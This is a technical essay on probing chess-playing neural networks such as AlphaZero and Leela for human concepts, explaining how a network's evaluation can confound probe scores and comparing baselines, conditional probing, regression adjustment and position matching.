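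This result is striking for a network that never saw a human game, but it is about v. ChessBase's *Winning starts with what you know* notes that a similar regression can recover piece values from game results without a network. Any good forecast of a game's result should give similar piece values, whether or not the forecaster counts pieces. In the toy model, regressing V on M and K returns the weights 0.8 and 0.6 exactly, even for a network that holds only V.

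The second version uses six Stockfish sub-scores: material, imbalance, mobility, king safety, threats and space. The team divided each by its standard deviation to make the weights comparable. McGrath and colleagues report that the weights for material and space are the first to differ significantly from zero, at 2,000 training steps. King safety, threats and mobility follow after 8,000 steps but grow substantially only from 32,000, when their probe scores also rise sharply. ChessBase describes how material's weight later declines as king safety's grows.

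Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and a co-author of the study, saw a similar order in AlphaZero's games before seeing the other results. He judged that the 16,000-step version had a crude sense of material, that the 32,000-step version had a solid one, and that king safety was the main improvement by 64,000 steps. His assessment makes it more credible that AlphaZero's judgement developed in that order. It can't show whether the network computes king safety as a separate quantity, because a single evaluation that took better account of exposed kings would lead to the same moves.

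The individual weights need more caution than the overall order, because the sub-scores overlap. Material and imbalance both depend on which pieces are on the board. Suppose, for illustration, that they have a correlation of 0.9 with each other and that material has a correlation of 0.6 with v. In an ordinary linear regression, with every variable rescaled to a variance of 1, the weights then depend heavily on the correlation between imbalance and v:

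| Correlation of imbalance with v | Weight for material | Weight for imbalance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.79 | −0.21 |
| 0.54 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.11 |

Imbalance correlates with a better evaluation in all three rows, yet its weight can be negative, zero or positive. The weight measures how v changes with imbalance when material stays fixed. Imbalance and material are so highly correlated that little independent variation is left to estimate it from. The tanh and the absolute errors in the real regression change the numbers but don't remove the problem.

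The preprint reports a small negative weight for imbalance. In the journal version, the weight is tiny at 32,000 steps and soon returns to about zero. Neither result shows that AlphaZero penalizes or ignores what imbalance measures. The team's finding that a probe can't decode imbalance from layer 20 better supports their view that imbalance plays no direct role in the evaluation.

More data wouldn't fix this. With 100,000 positions, random sampling error would be small even in the example above, but the weights would still shift when the list of concepts or the mix of positions changed. For instance, leaving imbalance out of the first row lowers material's weight from 0.79 to 0.60. The team's error bars cover three training runs with three samples each, so they show that the weights are reproducible for this set of six sub-scores. The regression omits Stockfish's other sub-scores, such as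 passed pawns, and the weights on the six may reflect some of their influence.

### The assumption behind the conclusions

McGrath and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero develops representations closely related to human concepts. This conclusion depends on their explicit assumption that a network represents a concept if a linear probe can predict the concept from a layer. They have acknowledged since the first version of the preprint, in November 2021, that they cannot tell a confounder from the concept itself.

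AlphaZero trained without human data, so it can't have picked up human concepts by imitating people. This doesn't control for value confounding, because AlphaZero learned directly from the results of games. Later readers have sometimes been less careful about this distinction. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* says that the lack of human training data controls for the most complicated confounds.

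Outsiders can't easily settle the matter by reanalysing the original network, since McGrath and colleagues write that sharing AlphaZero's weights or activations would be technically infeasible. Research in 2025 and 2026 has instead applied the method to other networks, and some of its results are relevant to interpreting AlphaZero's depth curves.

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* feeds the activations from each layer of a Leela network into its policy head, to see which move the network would choose if it stopped there. Playing strength rises from 1082 Elo at layer 10 to 2268 at the output, with most of the gain in the last few layers. This fits the suggestion that AlphaZero's late layers mostly select moves, although Leela has a different architecture.

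The same study examines puzzles that an intermediate layer solves but the final output gets wrong. In 97% of them, Leela's value head rates the position after the correct move higher than the position after the policy head's top move. So the policy head's top move can be one that the value head rates lower, which would be hard to explain if the layers they share encoded only an evaluation.

*Playing Dumb* varies the playing strength that Maia-2 imitates while keeping its weights fixed. Probe accuracy for the 172 concepts stays largely flat across skill levels, even though the moves change. The probes are therefore not just detecting which move Maia-2 is about to play. They could still be detecting its evaluation of the position, if that evaluation is much the same at every level and only the choice of move differs.

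## Baselines: the raw board, random labels, untrained networks and the evaluation alone

To interpret a probe's score, we need to know what a similar probe would score without the information it is supposed to detect. Baselines provide that comparison, and most require fitting only one more regression. The usual baselines test whether the score comes from the input, the probe or the architecture. To test for value confounding, we need a different baseline that predicts the concept from the network's evaluation alone.

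### The raw board

The first baseline trains the same probe on the network's input instead of a layer's activations. AlphaZero's input has 119 numbers for each square, or 7,616 in all. They record where every piece stands now and where it stood in the seven preceding positions, along with details such as castling rights. McGrath and colleagues ran this baseline and found that many concepts were easier to predict from the activations than from the input.

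Comparing a probe on the raw board with probes on the network's layers shows how easily a concept can be read from each, not how much information each contains. Every concept tested is a function of the position, so a flexible enough model could compute it from the raw board. The baseline is only useful if its probe has the same type and penalty as those trained on the layers.

The raw-board baseline tests whether a probe's score merely reflects piece locations that pass through the network unchanged. For example, a probe can predict each side's piece count almost perfectly from the input, so an equally good score at layer 20 doesn't show that AlphaZero learned to count pieces.

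A low raw-board score can be misleading, though. A linear probe could compute the material difference exactly by giving each piece its usual value on every square, with a minus sign for the opponent's pieces. The absolute values of those weights add up to 2,656. With λ = 0.003, the smallest value McGrath and colleagues tried, the sparsity penalty is about 8 if the labels are in pawns. If the variance of the material difference is below 8, always predicting the mean gives a lower loss than using the exact weights. One side's material count needs only half of these weights, for a penalty of about 4, and its variance is far larger, so using the exact weights gives the lower loss. A gain over the raw board may therefore mean only that the network represents in a few activations the information that the input spreads over hundreds of values.

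The raw-board baseline also doesn't control for value confounding. A good evaluation depends on how pieces interact, which a linear probe can't compute from their locations. A layer that encodes only the evaluation can therefore beat the raw board on any concept that correlates with winning.

### Random labels and control tasks

A probe with thousands of weights might score well by memorising its training data. To check for this, McGrath and colleagues also trained probes to predict a random number drawn from a normal distribution for each position. Without regularisation, a linear probe with 16,384 weights could fit about 16% of the variance of such labels on 100,000 training positions. On new positions its r² would be around −0.2, because the new labels are independent of the training labels.

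This makes the random target a weak check on test scores. No probe can predict fresh random numbers, however well it memorises, so the baseline score will be zero or below unless there is an error, such as the same positions appearing in both the training and test sets.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, came up with random labels that a probe can carry over to new examples. Their probes predicted each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model. In the control task, every word in the vocabulary gets a random tag and keeps it wherever it appears. ELMo had no reason to learn these tags, but a probe that can recognise words can memorise them and apply them in new sentences. Hewitt and Liang then define

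selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The more flexible network was barely more accurate on parts of speech, but it could memorise far more. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy only to 97.2%.

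Belinkov notes that it is less clear how to build control tasks for properties of whole sentences. Chess has the same difficulty because most positions outside the opening never recur. Parts of positions do recur, so a control task can use those instead. To test a king safety probe, one could assign a random number to each of the 64 squares and label every position with the number of the king's square. A probe that does well on this control could also have learned from the king's square alone that kings on g1 are usually safe and kings on e4 usually aren't.

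Another control could assign a random number to each game, to test whether the probe can identify which game a position came from. McGrath and colleagues sampled individual positions from 100,000 games. If the average game has 80 positions, about 63% of their test positions come from a game that also supplied a training position.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the labels in control tasks don't resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best model is a pure memoriser. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that only the probe can learn the control labels. Its method, which prompts the language model, reached 74.48% on a control task. That would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested otherwise.

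For chess, the bigger problem is that selectivity can be high when the property only correlates with something else in the representation. This contradicts the claim in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, that high selectivity indicates that the representation genuinely encodes the property. In the toy model from earlier, a layer that holds only the evaluation V gives an r² of 0.64 for material and about 0 for random labels, so selectivity is high even though the layer has no separate representation of material.

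### An untrained network

The next baseline is a new probe trained on the same positions, using activations from a copy of the network with random weights.

Random layers can help a probe. Each activation is an arbitrary nonlinear mixture of the input, and with thousands of these mixtures, a linear probe may be able to compute a concept that it couldn't compute from the board. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, a linear probe on an untrained network that received ELMo's word embeddings identified parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy, compared with 96.6% for a probe on ELMo's second trained layer. Without this baseline, readers could easily credit ELMo's training with nearly all of the 96.6%.

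In chess, the gap can be much larger. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, tested whether Leela's network represents future moves. They collected about 22,500 puzzles that Leela's policy solves and a much smaller network does not. Their probe had to predict the square on which the third move lands, counting the moves of both sides, so this is the player's second move. It gives each square y the score

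h_yᵀUᵀVh_t + c

Here h_y stands for the 768 activations on square y, and h_t for those on the square where the first move lands. U and V are learned matrices with 32 rows each (V is not the evaluation here), and c is a constant. The probe converts the 64 scores into probabilities. Jenner and colleagues trained it on 70% of the puzzles and tested it on the rest.

Probe accuracy peaked at 92% (± 1) after layer 12. Probes on a randomly initialised copy of Leela reached only 15% (± 2). Picking one of the 64 squares at random would be right less than 2% of the time, so a probe can beat chance without any learned activations, perhaps because the winning piece often lands near the enemy king. The other 77 percentage points depend on what Leela learned.

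*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* repeated the experiment. The probes reached up to 90% on 23,601 puzzles that Leela solves, and up to 79% on 8,648 "forgotten" puzzles, which an intermediate layer solves but the final output gets wrong. Probes on untrained networks also did worse on the forgotten puzzles, so some of the 11-point drop may come from those puzzles being harder to predict rather than from weaker look-ahead in Leela.

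The untrained baseline works well here because the evaluation alone is unlikely to explain the probe's accuracy. A single number for how good a position is can't specify which of 64 squares a piece will land on. The probe still finds the third move in most of the forgotten puzzles, even though Leela's value head gives the player an average winning chance of 21.6% in them, compared with 63.0% in the solved puzzles. The probe is therefore not just reading the evaluation, though it might be detecting something else that Leela learned, such as which squares are currently attractive for the player's pieces.

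For a concept like king safety, the same comparison with an untrained network is much weaker evidence. Training also gives the network a useful evaluation, which makes every concept that correlates with it easier to decode. So we should expect a gain over the untrained network whether the network has learned about king safety or the probe is only reading the evaluation.

The formula from the previous section, r² = q × ρ², shows how large this gain can be. If training raises q, the r² for the evaluation itself, from 0.05 to 0.9, the score for material rises from 0.03 to 0.58 and the score for king safety from 0.02 to 0.32, even though the layer never represents either concept separately. In an experiment covered later, Pálsson and Björnsson subtracted the untrained network's score and found that this didn't help.

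### The evaluation alone

Suppose a layer holds only the evaluation V, and a probe predicts king safety from that layer with an r² of 0.36. The table compares this score with each baseline. The values for the raw board and the untrained network are made up for illustration.

| Baseline | Baseline r² | Probe's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Raw board | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| Random labels | 0 | 0.36 |
| Untrained network | 0.12 | 0.24 |
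| Evaluation alone | 0.36 | 0 |

Only the last baseline exposes the problem. Computing it takes four steps:

1. Run the network on the positions used for the probe and record its evaluation of each one.
2. On the probe's training positions, fit a regression that predicts the concept from the evaluation. Use the validation positions to choose its settings.
3. Measure its r² on the probe's test positions.
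4. Compare this with the probe's r² on the same positions.

The regression should be flexible, such as an average over narrow bins of the evaluation or a set of decision trees. The usual reason for keeping probes linear doesn't apply here, because a regression on one number can only measure how well that number predicts the concept.

Predicting a concept from the evaluation with a straight line can make the evaluation baseline too low. Suppose six positions have material differences of ±1, ±9 and ±18, and the network's evaluation is v = tanh(material/4). The evaluation determines material exactly, but it barely changes between 9 and 18 points, so the best straight line has an r² of only 0.89. A linear probe on the activations just before the tanh would have an r² of 1. The probe would seem to beat the evaluation by 0.11, even though it reads the same quantity on a different scale.

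AlphaZero's value head gives a single number, the expected result, while Leela's gives probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss. The three probabilities make a stronger baseline because they can distinguish positions with the same expected result. A dead-drawn endgame and a wild middlegame that either side might win can both have an expected result of 0, but the probabilities could be 0%, 100% and 0% in the endgame and 50%, 0% and 50% in the middlegame. That difference would help to predict a concept such as the number of pieces left.

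The AlphaZero study uses two controls, the raw board and a random target, and both Leela studies above compare their look-ahead probes with an untrained network. None of these is a value-only baseline. McGrath and colleagues' regression of v on the concepts comes close, but it predicts the evaluation from several concepts at once, so we can't tell from its fit how much of a single concept, such as king safety, the evaluation can predict.

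### What the activations add

Subtracting the value-only score from the probe's score can hide information. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt et al., 2021) points out that a representation might contain exactly the part of a property that the baseline lacks and little else, so it would score below the baseline.

In the toy model, a layer might hold only M − 0.8V, the part of material that V can't predict linearly. A probe on this layer has an r² of 0.36 for material, against 0.64 for the evaluation alone. V and the layer together predict material perfectly, so the layer adds 0.36. Subtracting the evaluation's r² from the probe's gives −0.28, which makes the layer look as if it adds nothing.

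Conditional probing directly measures what the activations add to a baseline. It trains one probe on the baseline alone and another on the baseline and the activations together, then subtracts the first score from the second. In chess, the second probe would receive the activations and the flexible regression's prediction as inputs. Exempting that prediction from the sparsity penalty makes sense, because otherwise the probe may not use it fully.

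Conditional probing can change what a curve over depth seems to show. In the language model RoBERTa, subtracting the baseline's score from the probe's suggested that information about parts of speech fades in later layers. Using conditional probing, Hewitt and colleagues found that only the part already available from the word embeddings fades, while the rest persists into deeper layers. In AlphaZero, probe scores for imbalance and Stockfish's material also peak early and then fall. Conditional probing with the raw board as the baseline could test whether the information that fades is mostly about piece locations.

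The size of a gain also depends on how much room the baseline leaves. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, places each probe score between a floor, which is what a chosen set of simple inputs can predict, and a ceiling, which is what the full input can predict:

U = (r² − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg tested this on transformers that had to combine the results of simulated studies. When the data changed, the probe's r² fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and U rose from 0.78 to 0.82. The lower r² therefore didn't show that the representation had got worse. Garg also applied floors to four published claims about language models, including one that a model represents the state of an Othello board. Some of the claims held up, while the input text largely explained others.

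In chess, the highest possible r² for a computed label is 1, because the position determines the label. If the evaluation alone predicts material with an r² of 0.64, a probe that reaches 0.82 has covered half of the remaining distance. For king safety, where the evaluation alone might reach 0.36, a probe would cover half the distance at 0.68. For Stockfish's total score, the evaluation alone might reach 0.98, which would leave a probe almost nothing to add. A small gain there would be weak evidence either way about whether the network represents the concept.

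### Noise in the correction

*Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) uses probes to test whether a language model saw benchmark questions during training. A probe can often tell two sets of questions apart by topic or style, whether or not the model has seen either set. The paper therefore compares the probe with the best classifier that uses only such surface differences, and adds a random-label control. In chess, the value-only baseline, which is itself an estimate, has the same role as this surface classifier.

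Braun re-estimated the correction on different splits of the data and found that its standard deviation was 1.30 to 1.56 times that of the null distribution it was tested against, which is the spread of results expected by chance. Accounting for this extra noise raised the p-value of the one apparently significant result from 0.0075 to 0.0745.

A value-only baseline should give steadier results, since it has only one or a few inputs and perhaps 100,000 positions to learn from. But the probe it is compared with has thousands of weights, and some yes/no concepts are rare, so it is safer to repeat both fits on several splits and report how much the probe's gain over the baseline varies. Each split should keep all positions from a game on the same side.

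### Why beating the evaluation is not enough

Unless adding the activations clearly improves on the value-only baseline, the probe's score gives no evidence that the network represents a separate concept. The network might still represent one in a form that the probe can't detect.

A gain over the evaluation alone doesn't show that the network uses the concept as a separate quantity, because the gain can come from anything in the layer that helps to predict the concept. Piece locations are an obvious candidate, since they carry through from the input. Using the raw board and the evaluation together as the baseline would account for the part of this information that a linear probe can read from the input, but not for features the network computes for other purposes. In the toy model, a layer with V and K gives an r² of 1 for material, well above the floor of 0.64, whether or not the network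 uses material as a separate quantity.

The gain can even come from a second evaluation. AlphaZero's layers add to the activations they receive, so a late layer might still hold a crude early estimate, W = M + 0.25K, alongside the refined V = 0.8M + 0.6K. A linear probe can then compute

1.5W − 0.625V = M

The probe predicts material perfectly and easily beats the baseline, although the layer contains only two estimates of who is winning. Adding one of them, W, to the baseline would reveal this, but only a researcher who already knew that the layer contained W could do so.

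## Holding the evaluation fixed by regression and by choice of positions

A value-only baseline measures how much of a concept the evaluation predicts. To find out what else a layer encodes about the concept, researchers can subtract the part that the evaluation predicts from the concept's labels, or probe a set of positions in which the evaluation doesn't vary with the concept. Both methods prevent a probe from raising its score by decoding the evaluation, but they also introduce an error, because the evaluation is partly a result of the concept.

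### Subtracting the evaluation from the label

The regression method takes five steps:

1. Choose an evaluation and record it for every position.
2. On the probe's training positions, fit a curve g that gives the concept's average value at each evaluation v.
3. Subtract the curve from the concept's value c. The result, c − g(v), is the residual label.
4. Train a probe to predict the residual label from the activations.
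5. Calculate residual labels for the held-out positions with the same curve, and measure the probe's r² on them.

Suppose sides with an expected result of 0.5 are 2 pawns ahead on average. A side with that evaluation that is 5 pawns ahead gets a residual label of +3, and one that is 1 pawn behind gets −3. The evaluation can't predict these labels, so a probe that reads only the evaluation should score about 0.

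The curve has to be fitted to the training positions alone. Brain-imaging researchers learned this from a similar problem. Men's brains are about 15% larger than women's on average, so a program that identifies gender from brain scans may be detecting only size. Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018), in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, regressed brain size out of the scans. When they fitted the regression to the whole dataset, accuracy was too low, in some scenarios significantly below chance. The bias disappeared when they refitted the regression inside each fold of the cross-validation.

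A similar bias can arise with chess labels. Fitting a straight line to all positions makes the residual label exactly uncorrelated with the evaluation across those positions. If the two happen to correlate slightly in the training set, they must correlate in the opposite direction in the test set, and a probe that learned the training correlation will make test predictions in the wrong direction. This hardly matters with 100,000 positions, but it can matter with a few hundred.

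The chess procedure can closely follow the one in *Optimising network modelling methods for fMRI*, which predicts traits such as fluid intelligence from brain connectivity. That paper learns weights for the confounds on the training subset, then uses them to adjust the label both there and for the people left out. It also includes squared age among the confounds, in case the effect of age isn't linear.

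There is a stronger reason to fit a curve instead of a straight line in chess. AlphaZero's value head ends in tanh, so v barely changes once a side is winning easily. In the earlier example, with material differences of ±1, ±9 and ±18 and v = tanh(material/4), subtracting the best straight-line fit in v leaves a residual label of −4.1 for a side that is 9 points ahead and +4.6 for one that is 18 ahead. A linear probe on the number that enters the tanh gets an r² of 0.11 on these labels, although that number is the evaluation on another scale.

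Replacing the line with averages over bins of v doesn't necessarily help. With bins 0.05 wide, positions 9 and 18 points ahead fall into the same bin, and the probe still gets 0.10. Fitting the curve to the number that enters the tanh is better, and anyone who can run the network can record that number. Leaving out decided positions also works, but then the result applies only to games that are still undecided.

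### Partial correlation

For a single activation x, the calculation comes down to three correlations: x with material, x with the evaluation, and material with the evaluation. The partial correlation between x and material, holding V fixed, is

ρ(x,M | V) = (ρ(x,M) − ρ(x,V) ρ(M,V)) / √((1 − ρ(x,V)²)(1 − ρ(M,V)²))

The numerator subtracts the correlation we would expect if x were related to material only through V. In the example with M, K and V, ρ(M,V) is 0.8, so for an activation that correlates at 0.9 with V, the expected correlation with material is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If its actual correlation with material is also 0.72, the partial correlation is 0.

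The partial correlation removes V from both the activation and the label. The residual-label procedure removes it only from the label, which drops the factor 1 − ρ(x,V)² from the formula and gives a semipartial correlation. Snoek and colleagues instead remove the confound from the brain data. For linear probes, removing V only from the activations is equivalent to the conditional probing of Hewitt and colleagues, because the r² for the original label equals the gain in r² from adding the activations to V as predictors. These versions can give very different numbers for the same layer, so a study needs to state which one it used.

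### Which evaluation to subtract

The network's own output, v, is the natural choice for testing value confounding, because the probe may be reading it. In studies of training, though, v differs between checkpoints, so the residual label changes too, and a rising score may reflect that change.

A deep engine search gives the same evaluation of a position for every checkpoint. It estimates how good the position is, including tactics that the network misses. But regressing out the engine's evaluation doesn't fully remove the network's evaluation where the two disagree. Suppose a network overrates material and computes 0.96M + 0.28K, while the engine's evaluation is V = 0.8M + 0.6K. A probe on a layer that holds only the network's evaluation predicts material with an r² of 0.92. After regressing the engine's evaluation out of the material label, the r² is still 0.12.

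The game result is what AlphaZero trains on, and it doesn't depend on any program's opinion. For a single position, however, it is a very noisy measure of value, because players throw away winning positions and save lost ones. Suppose the result correlates at 0.5 with V and is otherwise unrelated to the position. The r² for material then changes as follows:

| Evaluation subtracted | Layer that holds only V | Layer that holds only K |
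|---|---|---|
| None | 0.64 | 0 |
| Game result | 0.43 | 0.02 |
| V | 0 | 0.64 |

Subtracting the game result leaves most of the confounding by position value. A researcher who stopped there would wrongly conclude that the first layer holds information about material beyond the evaluation.

Even the network's final output may be the wrong evaluation to subtract when probing an early layer. If a layer holds only the crude estimate W = M + 0.25K, its r² for material is 0.94 before subtracting V from the label and 0.15 afterwards. Training a probe to predict v from that layer and subtracting its output too would reduce the r² to 0.

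### How subtraction distorts the scores

The layer holds only king safety, which is independent of material in this example, yet the 0.64 in the last row of that table makes the layer appear to hold a lot of information about material.

The residual label for material is

M − 0.8V = 0.36M − 0.48K

Its variance is 0.36, and more of that variance comes from king safety than from material. The scores for different layers follow from this:

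| What the layer holds | r² before adjustment | r² after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| V only | 0.64 | 0 |
| K only | 0 | 0.64 |
| M only | 1 | 0.36 |
| M and K | 1 | 1 |

The first row shows the correction working as intended. The third row shows over-adjustment. This layer represents material perfectly, but its score drops to 0.36 because the probe's target is now a mixture of material and king safety. Extra material improves the evaluation, so subtracting everything that correlates with the evaluation also subtracts part of the material.

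The second row shows a spurious correlation. If two positions have the same evaluation but one side has less material in the first, that side must have something to compensate, which in this example can only be a safer king. Once V is fixed, king safety and material are therefore negatively correlated, even though they are unrelated across all positions. Statisticians call this collider bias, and it can arise whenever an analysis holds fixed a common effect of two causes.

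The full partial correlation makes the false link worse. The correlation between K and M given V is −1, because V and K together determine M. Conditional probing doesn't avoid the problem either. The evaluation alone predicts material with an r² of 0.64, and adding the layer that holds only K raises this to 1. Hewitt and colleagues' baseline was word embeddings, which are an input to the layers they probed, whereas the evaluation is an output that the concept helps to determine.

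This is also why advice from brain imaging only partly carries over. Snoek and colleagues define a confound as a variable that isn't of primary interest, correlates with the target and leaves a trace in the brain data. The evaluation fits the chess version of this definition well, but the definition doesn't specify whether the variable is a cause or an effect of the target. Subtracting the variable removes a misleading correlation if it is a common cause, but can create one if it is a common effect.

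The two errors are smaller for concepts that matter less to the evaluation. Suppose V is a sum of independent ingredients and the value-only baseline for a concept is B. After adjustment, a layer that holds only the concept scores 1 − B, and a layer that holds all the other ingredients separately, but neither the concept nor V, scores B. B is 0.64 for material in this example, but it might be 0.02 for a minor feature of the pawn structure. When B is that small, the adjustment causes almost no error, though there is also little value confounding to remove.

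Stockfish 8's sub-scores, which add up to its total, are at the other extreme. Subtracting the part of king safety that the total predicts leaves a label that contains the other sub-scores with minus signs. A layer that encodes those sub-scores would then do well on king safety simply because of how the label was built.

### Reading the two scores together

Neither score is enough by itself. If the r² is high before adjustment and near 0 afterwards, the evaluation can account for the probe's success. If the r² is near 0 before and high afterwards, as for the layer with only K, the adjusted score probably comes from a false link.

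If both scores are high, the layer holds more than the evaluation, but it may not hold the concept as a separate quantity, since a layer with V and K also scores 1 before and after. When the score falls but stays well above 0, as for the layer with only M, the size of the fall is a poor measure of how much of the original score was due to the evaluation.

In many late layers, the adjusted score adds nothing to what the baseline already shows. If a linear probe can read V exactly from the layer, then

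r² after = (r² before − B) / (1 − B)

This formula is the same as Garg's U with the evaluation as the floor and 1 as the ceiling. For the layer with only M, it would wrongly give 1 instead of 0.36, because V can't be read from that layer. The separate calculation is therefore most useful for layers that represent the evaluation poorly, which are also where over-adjustment lowers the score.

A researcher can instead leave the labels alone and adjust the probe's predictions afterwards. This involves training an ordinary probe for material, then regressing material on the evaluation and the probe's prediction in held-out positions. If the layer holds only V, the prediction is a multiple of V and adds nothing to the evaluation. If the layer holds only M, the probe's prediction gets all the weight. If it holds only K, the probe predicts the mean everywhere, which also adds nothing, so there is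 no false link in this example.

The false link can return when material and king safety correlate, as they probably do in real games. With a correlation of 0.5, the probe on the layer with only K predicts 0.5K, and the second regression finds

M = 1.25V − 1.5 × prediction

The fit is perfect, but the prediction has a negative weight. At equal evaluations, this probe predicts more material for the side that has less, so the negative weight shows that it isn't tracking material separately from the evaluation. A positive weight is less conclusive, since a probe on a layer that encodes V and K would also have one.

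Sometimes it is best to probe a layer where the adjustment isn't needed. Braun has a related problem when testing whether a language model has seen benchmark questions before. A model that has seen the questions answers more of them correctly, so a probe may detect correct answers instead of familiarity, even if the questions are matched for difficulty. Braun therefore reads the activations before the answer appears in the text.

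The closest equivalent in chess is an early layer from which the evaluation is hard to decode. If a probe for v reaches an r² of only 0.1 there, then by the formula r² = q × ρ², the final evaluation can contribute at most 0.1 to a concept's score. A much higher score must come from something else, such as piece locations or a cruder evaluation. The raw-board baseline can test for piece locations.

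### Comparing positions with the same evaluation

A researcher can also leave the labels unchanged and choose positions in which more material doesn't go with a better evaluation. Sound exchange sacrifices are a good source. The player gives up a rook for a knight or bishop, losing 2 points of material on the usual scale, but gets something like an attack on the king in return, so the evaluation stays about the same. The researcher can pair each of these positions with one that has level material and the same evaluation. A probe that reads only the evaluation can't distinguish the two.

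For a larger dataset, the researcher sorts positions into narrow bands of evaluation and keeps equal numbers from each band in which the side to move is ahead and behind in material. The label is still material, and this gives matching an advantage over regression. The table shows how often a probe could tell which side is ahead in the example, if M and K are normally distributed:

| What the layer holds | All positions | Matched positions |
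|---|---|---|
| V only | 79.5% | 50% |
| K only | 50% | 81% |
| M only | 100% | 100% |

Matching removes the value confounding without penalising the layer that represents material, but it creates the same false link as regression. Accuracy on the layer with only K rises from chance to 81%, because in the matched positions the side with less material usually has the safer king. A strong player told that a position is level and that Black's king is badly exposed might well make the same inference and guess that White has given up material.

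A better choice of positions can't remove this entirely. In the example, the covariance of M and V is 0.8 times the variance of M plus 0.6 times the covariance of M and K, so it can be 0 only if M and K have a negative covariance. If V had more ingredients, king safety could be uncorrelated with material, but some other advantage would then have to go with having less material.

The researcher can at least choose which advantage that is, for example by training the probe on sacrifices that lead to an attack on the king and testing it on sacrifices that lead to a dangerous passed pawn. A probe that counts material should do well on both, while one that detects exposed kings should fail on the second. Failure would therefore be evidence that the probe relies on a particular kind of advantage, but success wouldn't show that it counts material, because a probe that reads some general measure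 of compensation could also pass.

Matching also discards a lot of data. In the example, it keeps 41% of positions, mostly ones where neither side is far ahead. At V = 0, the researcher can keep every position. At V = 2, the side to move is ahead in material 99.6% of the time, so matching keeps less than 1% of positions. *Confounds in neuroimaging* describes the same problem when men and women are matched on strength. Most of the strongest and weakest people are dropped, which reduces statistical power and narrows the range of cases the model learns from.

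Matching can inflate accuracy too. In simulations, Snoek and colleagues found that choosing a subsample in which the confound and the target are uncorrelated tends to remove the cases that are hard to classify. To check for this in chess, one could train an ordinary probe on all the training positions, then score it separately on the held-out positions that matching keeps and those it discards. If the probe does better on the positions that matching keeps, high accuracy on the matched set partly reflects easier positions.

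### What chess studies have done instead

No chess study appears to have adjusted its probes for the evaluation, by regression or by matching. McGrath and colleagues regressed v on the concepts, but this did not adjust their probes. It is less certain that no Go study has made such an adjustment. Pálsson and Björnsson's short survey of probing in chess, Hex and Go doesn't mention any study that did.

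Balancing the labels in a dataset does not hold the evaluation fixed. Hammersborg and Strümke, for example, built each of their datasets from 250,000 positions with the concept and 250,000 without it, but a probe that uses only the evaluation can still do well on them.

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* also measures which concepts each layer of Leela favours, by calculating how the layer's preferred moves would change Stockfish 8's sub-scores. Position value could affect this measure too. Because the sub-scores add up to an evaluation, a layer that only finds better moves might appear to favour several concepts more strongly. Comparing the layer's preferences among moves of equal evaluation would help to separate concept preference from move quality, although the false link would also apply there.

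### Moving probes to Chess960

Lomasov and colleagues changed the positions for a different reason. They wanted to test whether the network trained by Ruoss and colleagues relies on memorised patterns, so they moved probes from standard chess to Chess960. They took the drop in accuracy as evidence that it does. Their 240 Chess960 positions, 40 for each of six themes, come from high-level games, and annotators rated above 2200 labelled them.

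The 11-point fall on knight outposts is one of the largest. Accuracy fell for all six themes with each of the study's three types of probe. The abstract gives the drop as 10–20%, but in percentage points the 18 drops range from 1.5 to 11.7 and average 7.6.

A simpler explanation than memorisation is that the probes relied on correlations in their training positions. Both tests use the same network and the same probe weights, which were fitted to the standard positions. If outposts in the Strategic Test Suite tend to come with certain pawn structures, a probe may have learned to detect those structures. The lemma of Kumar and colleagues shows that this can happen even when the network represents the concept perfectly. The probe's accuracy would then fall on positions with different pawn structures, whatever the network had learned.

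Different people also selected and labelled the two sets of positions, so the sets differ in more than the starting arrangement. A useful control would be a new set of standard positions chosen by the annotators of the Chess960 set. If accuracy fell on those as well, the Chess960 starting positions couldn't be the main cause of the drop.

The two explanations make different predictions about probes trained on Chess960. If the network lacks the concept there, such probes should do badly however many positions they learn from. If the original probes had learned the wrong correlations, new ones should recover. The results so far don't settle this:

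| Probe | Trained on standard chess, tested on Chess960 | Trained and tested on Chess960 |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse vector | 73.9% | 72.0% |
| Logistic regression | 69.3% | 65.3% |
| Small neural network | 55.1% | 59.5% |

These are averages over the six themes. Training on Chess960 didn't help the two linear probes, which seems to favour the memorisation explanation. However, with 240 positions and five-fold cross-validation, each probe trained on only about 192 positions, so its low score may be due to a lack of data. The neural network probe improved on all six themes but was the weakest throughout.

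Lomasov and colleagues also trained probes on both sets together, and the sparse vector then reached 82.2% on outposts. That score is for a mixed test set, so it doesn't show how the probe did on the Chess960 positions. The small samples also make individual comparisons uncertain. If a theme's test set has 40 positions with the theme and 40 without, an accuracy of 72% has a standard error of about 5 points.

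Evidence from actual play is mixed. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a similar network of about 270 million parameters on standard chess. Its Lichess rating was 1571 in Chess960 and 1550 in standard chess, so it seemed to play Chess960 no worse. Against weakened versions of Stockfish, it did much worse in Chess960, where it was 124 Elo points below skill level 2, compared with 115 points above it in standard chess. Full-strength Stockfish had played the first ten moves of these games, so the network's difficulty was not limited to the opening moves.

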